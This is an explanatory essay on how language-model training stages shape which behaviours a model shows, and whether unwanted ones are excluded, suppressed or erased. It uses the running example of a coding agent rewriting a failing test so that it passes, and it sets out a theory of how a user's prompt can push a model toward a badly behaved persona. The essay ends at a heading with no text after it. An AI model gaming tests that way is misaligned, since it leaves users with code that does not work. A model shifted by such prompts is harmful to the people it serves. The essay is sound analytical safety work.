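# How training shapes the behaviours a language model can show, and whether unwanted ones can be removed

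## Training stages, behaviour spaces and three meanings of pruning

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. Developers train them in stages. In the first stage, by far the largest, the model learns a wide range of behaviours from a huge body of varied text. Later stages change which of those behaviours users are likely to see. Some of the behaviours are unwelcome, such as abuse, deceit and giving usable instructions for making a weapon. Developers can try to prevent such behaviour from forming, make it rare, or destroy it once it has formed. The results can look identical from the outside, so the terms for these approaches need to be kept distinct.

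### Why prediction teaches many speakers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution over next tokens given the tokens before them. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. A whole response *y* to a prompt *x* therefore has the probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

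Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to lower the average of −log p(actual next token) over real documents. Assigning the actual next token a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 for that token, compared with 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

The loss is computed the same way for passages worth imitating as for the rest. A large text collection contains phishing emails, forum quarrels and villains' monologues as well as recipes and lecture notes, and the loss falls as the model gets better at predicting how each of them continues. For example, a model that always predicted an apology after an insult would predict forum threads badly.

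Good prediction also depends on working out who is writing. Andreas imagines an encyclopedia written by a committee in which some members believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single unnamed author. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but a model can predict the end of an article better if it infers from the beginning which kind of author wrote it. Web text has much the same structure. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation requires some representation of what each character believes and wants.

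A persona, in this sense, is a consistent set of traits, values and style that a model can simulate when it writes as a particular speaker, such as a careful doctor or a con artist. Marks and colleagues propose that the helpful assistant of a chat product is also a persona, which post-training selects and refines.

### The stages in order

Leading companies publish few details of their training, so the example here uses figures from the Olmo 3 models. The Allen Institute for AI released the models' data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents their training stage by stage.

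**Pretraining** ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, including academic PDFs. The training signal is the next-token loss at every position. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model asked for the capital of France might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

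**Midtraining** still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different text. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, with some instruction data and written-out reasoning mixed in to prepare for later stages. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, taught the models to handle long documents. The term has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. Lambert groups it with post-training, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) generally counts its text as "pretraining data", so a claim about pretraining data may also cover midtraining.

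**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. It trains the model on example conversations, with markers that show who is speaking. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt so that only the response tokens count. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model included about 2.3 million synthetic reasoning examples from two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Because SFT supplies the text to imitate, it can raise the probability of a response that the model would almost never have produced on its own.

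**Preference training** uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these judgements to give responses a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of responses. Olmo 3 Think used roughly 200,000 such pairs. Lambert explains that preference training gives feedback on whole responses, whereas SFT works token by token. It also includes negative feedback, which moves the model away from the rejected response.

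**Reinforcement learning** (RL) on tasks with checkable answers was the last training stage for Olmo 3 Think and used about 105,000 prompts. The model samples responses, a program or another model scores them (for example, by running unit tests or checking a final number), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training cannot directly reinforce a response the model never samples, because that response receives no reward.

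The 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days to produce, with about 47 spent on the stages up to the base model and about 9 on post-training. Lambert reports that RL is taking a growing share of the computing budget, and that in several 2026 recipes developers train multiple specialist models with SFT and heavy RL and then distil them into one, instead of taking a single model through each stage in turn. These recipes still use the training signals described above.

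### Behaviour space and support

Suppose a user gives a coding agent the prompt "This unit test fails. Make it pass." Here are three possible responses, with invented probabilities:

- The agent repairs the faulty function: 95 in 100. This behaviour is common.
- The agent rewrites the test so that it passes whatever the function does: 1 in 1,000. This behaviour is present but rare.
- The agent repairs the function by correctly calling a library that appeared only after its training ended: perhaps 1 in 10⁴⁰. For practical purposes this behaviour is absent.

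A model's behaviour space is all the responses it can give across all contexts, with the probability of each. If a user adds that only the test results will be checked, rewriting the test may become common, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The rate of a behaviour is therefore always relative to a set of prompts.

The support is the set of responses with a probability above zero. This strict definition is almost useless for describing what training does. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that softmax, the function that converts the network's scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability as long as the scores are finite. The support then contains every finite response that the generation rules permit, including correct use of the unknown library. Ordinary training therefore cannot remove a response from the support, but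 can make it extremely improbable. Wu and colleagues turn to a practical version, in which a question counts as accessible to a model if the probability of a correct response exceeds some small threshold under stated sampling settings. The definition includes the settings because some samplers discard the least likely tokens, which sets their probabilities to exactly zero.

### Measuring a behaviour space

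The simplest measure is the rate of a behaviour, the share of sampled responses that show it. If the rate on a prompt is *s*, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For the rewritten test, with a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 10% in a hundred samples and 63% in a thousand. A developer who tests a hundred times will probably miss a behaviour that a large user base encounters every day. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a behaviour never appears in 8,192 samples, its rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/n.

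For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the usual estimator. They generate *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all wrong. With 5 correct answers in 100 samples, pass@10 is about 0.42. Putting the observed 5% into 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰ gives 0.40, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut runs consistently low. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out what the estimator assumes: the samples must be independent draws for the same prompt, and *n* should be reasonably large relative to *k*.

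Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem in one attempt. Pass@k for a large *k* comes closer to measuring practical support, because one success in thousands of attempts counts as solving the problem. A model can therefore score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k.

Neither number measures how much the samples differ from each other. Karouzos and colleagues measure this by converting each response into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and taking the mean cosine distance over all pairs. A mean of zero indicates that the responses all have the same meaning. They also use the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct responses. For sixteen samples, it ranges from 1, if all are identical, to 16, if none resembles another. Sixteen differently worded explanations of the same bug fix would score close to 1. High diversity is not good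 in itself, because wrong answers tend to be wrong in many ways, so they also compute diversity among the correct responses alone.

### Knowledge and disposition

The agent is unlikely to use the unknown library or rewrite the test. It doesn't know how to use the library, whereas it is able to rewrite a test but seldom does.

Work on evaluation makes a similar distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. They need to be measured separately because a system can fail a task it has the skill for. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) traces some failures to tendencies that distort decisions, such as a willingness to take risks. In safety testing, *PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, rather than what they are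 able to do. Tice and colleagues apply the idea of propensity to base models with the term "alignment prior". It means the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona, so it describes a disposition as a region of behaviour space.

The remedies may have to differ as well. Detailed knowledge of how to culture a pathogen appears in a fairly narrow set of documents, which a developer could filter out before pretraining. Dishonesty isn't confined to a small set of documents, and a model needs to understand lying in order to summarise a novel or spot a fraud. Withholding all text about lies would make the model much less capable, so the realistic aim is a model that understands lying but does not lie. With dangerous knowledge, however, training a model only to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and anyone who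 holds the weights can try to train the refusal away.

### Exclusion, suppression and erasure

People who speak of pruning a model's behaviour can mean any of three things.

Exclusion keeps a model from learning a behaviour or a piece of knowledge at all, usually by leaving material out of the training data. It does not guarantee what the model will output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) observes that a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce something resembling him, because models generalise beyond their training examples.

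Suppression makes a learned behaviour unlikely but leaves in place whatever supports it inside the model. Refusal training can work this way. The typical risk is reactivation, where the behaviour returns after further training.

Erasure destroys the internal representations that support the behaviour. It is the stated goal of much research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model resemble one that never saw certain data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of that term, uses a model trained without that data as its reference. By that standard, lowering the probability of an answer, overwriting the answer or filtering it from the output does not count as unlearning. Even the reference model may give the unwanted output some probability if the remaining data point towards it.

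Four kinds of observation help to tell these outcomes apart. The table gives what each would show in a clean case.

| Outcome | Sampling with ordinary prompts | Prompts designed to draw the behaviour out | Further fine-tuning | Probing internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Absent | Absent, unless the model can infer it from other knowledge | Learned as slowly as by a model new to it | No trace |
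| Suppression | Rare or absent | May return | Returns quickly | Trace remains |
| Erasure | Absent | Absent, with the same exception | Learned as slowly as by a model new to it | No trace |

Exclusion and successful erasure leave the same evidence and can be distinguished only by the training history. In practice, the hard question is whether a behaviour that no longer appears in the samples has been suppressed or removed.

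In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure writing and reading separately. They train models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tune them on text that avoids some of its rules. A generation probe counts how often a model's own output still uses the dropped rules. A representation probe replaces one expression in an input with an equivalent built with a dropped rule, then compares the model's internal states for the two versions. If the states match, the model still treats the two expressions as equivalent, even if it rarely writes the second.

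To test for factual knowledge, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal activations. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to its middle layers to see whether the answer appears there before later layers remove it. Fine-tuning tests need a comparison because any capable model learns facts from examples. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) retrains the model on half of the supposedly forgotten facts, checks whether it recovers the other half, and runs a control with facts the model never learned.

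Kaleem also checks the tests themselves on models whose state is known: one that learned the facts, one that never did, and one that no longer gives the answers although its frozen lower layers still encode them. A test cannot certify erasure unless it can distinguish the suppressed model from the one that was never taught the facts. Sampling cannot do this. Linear probes, the logit lens and relearning speed can, but they can disagree about models that have undergone real unlearning methods, where probes may find nothing even though the model relearns the facts quickly. A warning sign that is easier to compute uses only output probabilities. A model that never learned a person's birthplace should not rank the true city far below the alternatives, so if the correct answer is much less likely than it would be in such a model, that suggests suppression.

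These tests work well for facts, because there is one right answer to look for and a developer can train a comparison model that was never taught the fact. They are less suited to a disposition such as rewriting inconvenient tests, because there is no single token to probe for and it is harder to say what data would have to be left out of training for a model never to acquire it.

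## How reward and preference training change the odds of each behaviour

Preference training and reinforcement learning raise the probability of responses that score well and lower the probability of the rest. The usual objective also penalizes moving far from the starting model. With that penalty, the objective has an exact solution, which shows how rare an unwanted response would become if training ran to completion. A similar calculation, under stronger assumptions, shows how much a user's text could raise the response's probability again.

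### The exact solution

Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x* when this stage of training begins, usually after SFT. This starting model is the reference model. Let π(y | x) be the corresponding probability in the model under training, and let r(x, y) be the reward for the response. Training tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over responses sampled from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely produced. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. All logarithms here are natural.

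To find the best π for a given prompt, define a new distribution

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z. When this replaces *r* in the objective, π_ref cancels, leaving

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity to show that KL-regularised RL amounts to matching a target distribution, the reference model reweighted towards higher-reward outputs.

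Suppose a model gives one of three kinds of answer to a rude customer, and β is 0.25.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.60 | 1 | 54.6 | 32.76 | 0.991 |
| Evasive | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Hostile | 0.10 | −1 | 0.0183 | 0.00183 | 0.000055 |

The hostile answer falls from 1 in 10 responses to about 1 in 18,000. The result is very sensitive to β. With β at 1, the hostile answer would still appear about once in 53 responses, and with β at 0.1, about once in 2.9 billion.

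### What multiplication preserves

The optimum multiplies each response's starting probability by a positive number, so a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, and any other response keeps some probability as long as rewards are finite. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the second point for a finite set of possible actions.

In this example, the optimum keeps a little of the hostile answer because removing it entirely would lower the score. A model that was always helpful would get the full reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.128, for a total of 0.872, while the optimum scores 0.875. Raising a response's probability slightly above zero always reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the reward.

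The exact zero matters less than it seems, since softmax gives every token some probability. It also depends on the direction of the penalty. The version above, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses instead. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum under the forward KL as β · π_ref / (Λ − r), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This optimum can give probability to top-scoring responses that the reference model never produces. It also reduces the probability of bad responses less than the reverse KL does. In the customer example, it would leave the hostile answer at about 1 in 86. The direction matters in practice because implementations of GRPO, a popular RL algorithm that scores each response against others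 sampled for the same prompt, may have estimated the forward KL by accident.

For the usual penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues work with the ratio between two responses, in which Z cancels:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

If two responses earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The coding agent described earlier starts out 950 times as likely to repair the faulty function as to rewrite the test. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, both responses earn full reward and the ratio stays at 950 to 1, whatever the value of β. At the optimum, the rewritten test becomes slightly more common, because probability moves from failed attempts to both responses. The same holds for good but unusual behaviour. *SAGE* (2026) describes how this kind of RL neglects rare lines of reasoning that reach correct answers, because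 the update multiplies their small initial probability.

When the rewards differ, β determines whether a better but initially rarer response becomes more likely than a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good responses. One has a reward of 0.75, and the other has a reward of 1 but is nearly seven times rarer at the start. The formula predicts that the rarer response becomes the more likely one when β is below about 0.13. In their simulation, the switch happened between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

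### Where training departs from the formula

The optimum describes the end of a process that developers stop early, and that learns only from the responses it samples. Once the hostile answer is down to 1 in 18,000, a batch of 1,000 responses has about a 5% chance of containing one, so training rarely gets to penalise it directly. Sampling limits the upward direction too. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³⁴. On paper that would bring a response with a starting probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ to the top, but no training run would ever sample it. (Whether RL can still reach new behaviours by small steps is a matter for experiment.)

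Some developers leave out the KL penalty. The optimum then puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. If several responses tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good, so the model's final division depends on the course of training.

The derivation also assumes that training can change the probability of each response independently. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so changing the probability of one alters others. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, then applied DPO with text from one source as the preferred response and text from the other four as the rejected one. The models became less likely to produce text from the preferred source as well as the rejected ones. DPO's loss depends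 on how much the preferred response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can improve while both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to text that appears in neither half of the training pairs.

The formula is therefore a good guide to what the objective favours, but it does not reliably predict the exact rate of a behaviour in a finished model. Finding out whether the hostile answer occurs at a rate of 1 in 18,000 requires measuring it.

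### How preference training magnifies majorities

The standard reward model for preference training, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that a rater prefers *y* to *y′* with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). If a share *p* of raters prefers *y*, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

exp(r(y) − r(y′)) = p / (1 − p)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, insert this into the KL-regularised optimum. For two possible responses, the result is

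π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The expression for the other response is the same, with 1 − *p* in place of *p*. The result applies to both RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimum because DPO only rearranges the formula for it to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities.

Preference training exaggerates the majority's preference because it raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which gives an exponent between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and raters split 60 to 40. With β at 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's choice about 98% of the time. If raters split 80 to 20, it does so 99.9999% of the time. With β at 0.01, even a 51/49 split among raters leads the model to give the majority's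 choice about 98% of the time.

A small majority of raters can thus determine almost all of a model's behaviour on a question. If 60% of them prefer the more flattering of two answers, the optimal model nearly always flatters. Slocum and colleagues focus mainly on political and social questions, where a model that agrees with the largest group 99% of the time misrepresents a divided public. They also expect the effect to hurt problem solving. If 60% of preferred geometry solutions use one technique and 40% use another, the trained model may try the first every time, even on problems that need the second.

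Sometimes the magnification helps. In the Anthropic preference data that Slocum and colleagues use, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this is probably noise. Magnification then works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues let developers choose how much to magnify by splitting the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards variety (the entropy of the model's output), and the other rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. The exponent on *p* becomes 1 divided by the weight on variety. A weight of 1 with a uniform reference gives the original 60/40 split. In their experiments an intermediate setting worked best, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far.

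### Competing explanations of mode collapse

A mode is a cluster of similar responses that a model is likely to give. In mode collapse, the model's output concentrates on one or a few modes. Researchers have repeatedly measured a loss of variety after post-training, but they disagree about the cause.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute narrow output to the target distribution, which is what training would produce if it optimised its objective perfectly. When β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference model, is 0.001, a value they describe as common, a response with a reward just 0.1 higher than another that started out equally likely ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the one that was most likely under the reference model remains the most likely. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would therefore produce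 narrow output.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every action keeps some probability. The mathematics is consistent, and the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still in the support, but in practice the model will never produce it.

Other researchers attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL penalises a model heavily for giving responses that the target makes unlikely, but only lightly for missing one of the target's modes. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that RL loses diversity for this reason, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes a training method that approximates the forward KL instead. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters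 when a model is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve is fitted to two peaks. If a model is flexible enough to match the whole target, both directions have the same optimum. Their remedy keeps the penalty and changes the rewards, giving good but rare responses a bonus that cancels their low starting probability. It improved diversity with either direction of KL, which is good evidence that the target is at least part of the cause, though direction may still matter when training stops well short of the optimum.

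Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path that training takes when it only maximises reward. Let *p* be the probability of an outcome and *a* its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. They show that under idealised continuous training

d/dt log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

The update to each answer is scaled by that answer's probability. Suppose two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.2, but their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common one becomes even more likely relative to the other. This effect weakens as wrong answers become rarer, because the advantages shrink towards zero. Training can therefore end with one of two equally rewarded answers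 dominating, even though the objective favours neither. A KL penalty counteracts this drift, and at the optimum it restores the ratio between the two answers' probabilities in the reference model.

Sinha and colleagues' correction divides each reward by the frequency of the outcome. They tested it on a grid with several equally good destinations. In two dimensions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one destination, while the corrected version reached them all and reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the gain was much smaller, with the distance falling from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

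At the optimum given by the formula, the coding agent would still rewrite the test once for every 950 honest repairs. Training on reward alone would tend to make rewriting even rarer. If the agent had started out rewriting tests more often than it made honest repairs, training on reward alone would tend to make rewriting even more common.

### Context as evidence

The discussion so far assumes a fixed prompt, but users choose their own. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, of how far context can change a trained model's behaviour.

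They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence. They then write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved part, P₊ a well-behaved part, and α the weight of the bad part before any prompt. By Bayes' rule, after a text *s* the odds on the bad part are

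[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The first factor is the prior odds, and the second measures how much better the bad part predicts the text. Suppose α is 1 in 18,000, a figure borrowed from the hostile answer, and each sentence of context is ten times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. After four sentences the odds are 10,000 to 18,000, which gives the bad part a weight of 36%. After five they are 100,000 to 18,000, or 85%. If the bad part were a thousand times rarer, this change would happen only three sentences later.

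Theorem 1 generalises this. Wolf and colleagues write β for the strength of the evidence per sentence. To keep it apart from the KL penalty, call it *D*. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The model is a mixture as above, with α greater than zero.
- Whatever the prompt, the average score of the bad part is at most γ, where γ is a negative number no lower than −1.
- The bad part is distinguishable from the good one. After any number of sentences drawn from the bad part, the KL divergence from the bad part's next-sentence distribution to the good part's is, on average, greater than *D*.

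Then, for any positive ε, there is a prompt of

(1/D) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. In the illustration *D* is log 10, or about 2.3. With ε at 0.1 the formula gives 5.9, so six sentences are enough to bring the model within 0.1 of the bad part's own worst guaranteed average.

The proof starts from distinguishability, which means that the expected log-ratio log(P₋/P₊) grows by more than *D* with each sentence. At least one text must have a log-ratio at or above the average, so a text of *n* sentences exists for which the ratio exceeds exp(nD). Once the ratio is much larger than 1/α, the bad part dominates the mixture's behaviour. The proof doesn't establish how easily someone could find such a text, since nobody has access to the true parts of a model.

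Further theorems, some with extra assumptions, cover common defences. If the developer puts a well-behaved text before the user's, the amount of text the user needs to overcome it grows in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good part, so the user needs more text than in a single prompt. Sampling *n* responses and keeping the best adds only log(n)/D sentences to the text the user needs, which is two sentences in the illustration when *n* is 100.

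The theory fits with the KL-regularised optimum because both add and subtract log-odds. In the customer example, training lowered the log-odds of a hostile answer against a helpful one by 8, which is the reward gap of 2 divided by β. Each sentence of contrary evidence adds 2.3, so four would more than offset this drop. This assumes that training doesn't change the strength of the evidence, which may not be true.

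### How well the assumptions fit real models

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so the first assumption has little content without the other two. For a base model, the different sources of its training text are natural candidates for the parts. Reward training changes the parts as well as their weights. Applied to whole texts, the KL-regularised formula would produce another mixture, with each part tilted towards higher reward. The bad part would have less weight, and its worst sentences would become less likely within it, so it might no longer satisfy the second assumption.

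That assumption is demanding because it requires a part that behaves badly on average after every possible prompt. An agent that rewrites tests only when it expects nobody to read the code has no obvious part of this kind. The abstract of Wolf and colleagues' paper extends the conclusion to any behaviour with a finite probability, which is broader than the theorem. A model might occasionally produce a hostile sentence in many contexts without having a persistently hostile part for the context to bring out.

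Distinguishability is the assumption most likely to fail over long texts, because it requires evidence to keep arriving at a minimum rate. Suppose the first sentence favours the bad part 10 to 1 and each later one carries half as much log-evidence as the one before. The total can never exceed 100 to 1, so a part that starts at 1 in 18,000 never gets beyond about 1 in 180. Evidence could fade like this if the good part also learns from context. A polite assistant that has read several lines of an abusive letter will also predict more abuse in the next line. Wolf and colleagues show that the requirement can be relaxed to allow evidence that fades slowly, as a power of the length, but the prompts then have to be longer.

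Wolf and colleagues also estimated α and *D* for Llama 2 chat models by comparing each model with a copy fine-tuned to show the opposite behaviour. Values of log(1/α) between 18 and 30 seemed possible, which puts α between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 10 trillion. *D* was between 5 and 20. For agreeableness in the 13-billion-parameter model, the fitted values predicted a change after about three sentences, close to what they observed. However, the fine-tuned copy is a stand-in for the bad part, so this match does not show that the original model contains such a part. In the same tests, *D* was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. From this, they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each sentence of context has more effect.

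Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian picture more directly by fitting curves to how a behaviour becomes more likely as examples are added to the context. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower estimated prior for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but with enough examples the estimated weight on unsafe behaviour still approached 1 in both. This is what we would expect if post-training had changed the prior and left the underlying behaviour intact. The evidence for Bayesian updating itself is weaker. Across seven instruction-tuned models, a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation fitted slightly better, and most of the differences between curves were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

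Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian learner's forecast should stay the same on average when it first fills in some missing observations from its own predictions. In experiments with simple artificial data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old, violated this condition in some settings. The finding counts against the simplified account in which every sentence adds a fixed amount of evidence for one of two stable characters. It doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem does not assume that the order of sentences is irrelevant.

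Limiting the length of the context can protect a model in principle, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. If each sentence favours the bad part by 10 to 1 and the context is capped at 100 sentences, the bad part would stay in the minority if α were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The KL-regularised formula allows reductions that large when β is small. Training on sampled responses is unlikely to achieve them, because the behaviour stops appearing in the samples long before α gets that low. Current models also accept far more than 100 sentences, so α would have to be even lower.

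Wolf and colleagues are more hopeful about methods that act on the model while it runs, such as steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the effects of context and steering in one equation. In it, the log-odds of a persona are its prior log-odds plus the evidence from the text, and steering shifts that total by an amount that doesn't depend on the input. If this is right, a fixed amount of steering increases the amount of contrary text needed to overcome it, but enough text still can.

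The theorem describes what the model would write, not what reaches the user, so it does not apply to a separate filter that can withhold every response. Such a filter can keep a behaviour from users even when the context has made it the model's most likely response, provided that the filter recognises it. Choosing the best of *n* samples cannot do this if all of them are bad, because it always lets one through.

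## How much variety post-training removes, and at which stage

The largest measured loss of variety can come during supervised fine-tuning, before the preference training and RL that the theory of mode collapse is about. Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss across 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, covering the base model and three lines of post-training that start from it. On each of 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, they drew 16 responses per prompt and measured how far apart the final answers were in meaning.

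The Think line goes through SFT on reasoning examples from two teacher models, then DPO, then RL. The Instruct line uses the same three methods, but its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources and contain no written reasoning. The RL-Zero line applies RL directly to the base model, in six versions that differ in reward or training length. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the tasks.

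| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The mean cosine distance between responses fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of distinct responses among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Sampling settings explain little of this decline. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a lower temperature than the base model's developers recommend, but the lower temperature reduced the base model's diversity by only 11%.

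On a story-writing task, Think's stories were more alike in meaning than the base model's but more varied in wording. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model rated Think's stories better than the base model's 97% of the time.

The RL-Zero result doesn't prove that RL preserves variety, because a model that has barely learned anything new will keep most of its variety, and most of these models changed little in other respects too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they answered 50 to 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception is a coding version with longer training. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% in the base model to 66.5%, yet its overall diversity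 on that task was slightly higher than the base model's. So RL can sometimes make a model much more accurate without reducing the overall diversity of its output.

### Training data or training method

DPO removed 4 points of variety from the Think line and 23 from the Instruct line, so the method alone doesn't determine the loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much variety the SFT data had left for DPO to remove. The Think model's SFT examples come from two related teachers and cover a narrow range. After SFT on these examples, the preferred and rejected responses in DPO are both close to the model's usual answer, so DPO has little contrast to train on. The Instruct model enters DPO with more variety and loses more of it.

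The best evidence that the choice of training data affects diversity comes from the Instruct line, whose SFT stage starts from the Think model that had already been through SFT. This second round of SFT used a different dataset and restored a median of 40% of the diversity lost in the first.

This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the two datasets also differ in their mix of tasks and in whether they include written reasoning, and the Instruct model trained on both. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the loss varies together with the data's composition. They leave a direct test, which would change only the number of teachers, to future work. The two lines also finish at nearly the same level, which suggests that broader SFT data may postpone the loss without preventing much of it.

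### Switching off written reasoning

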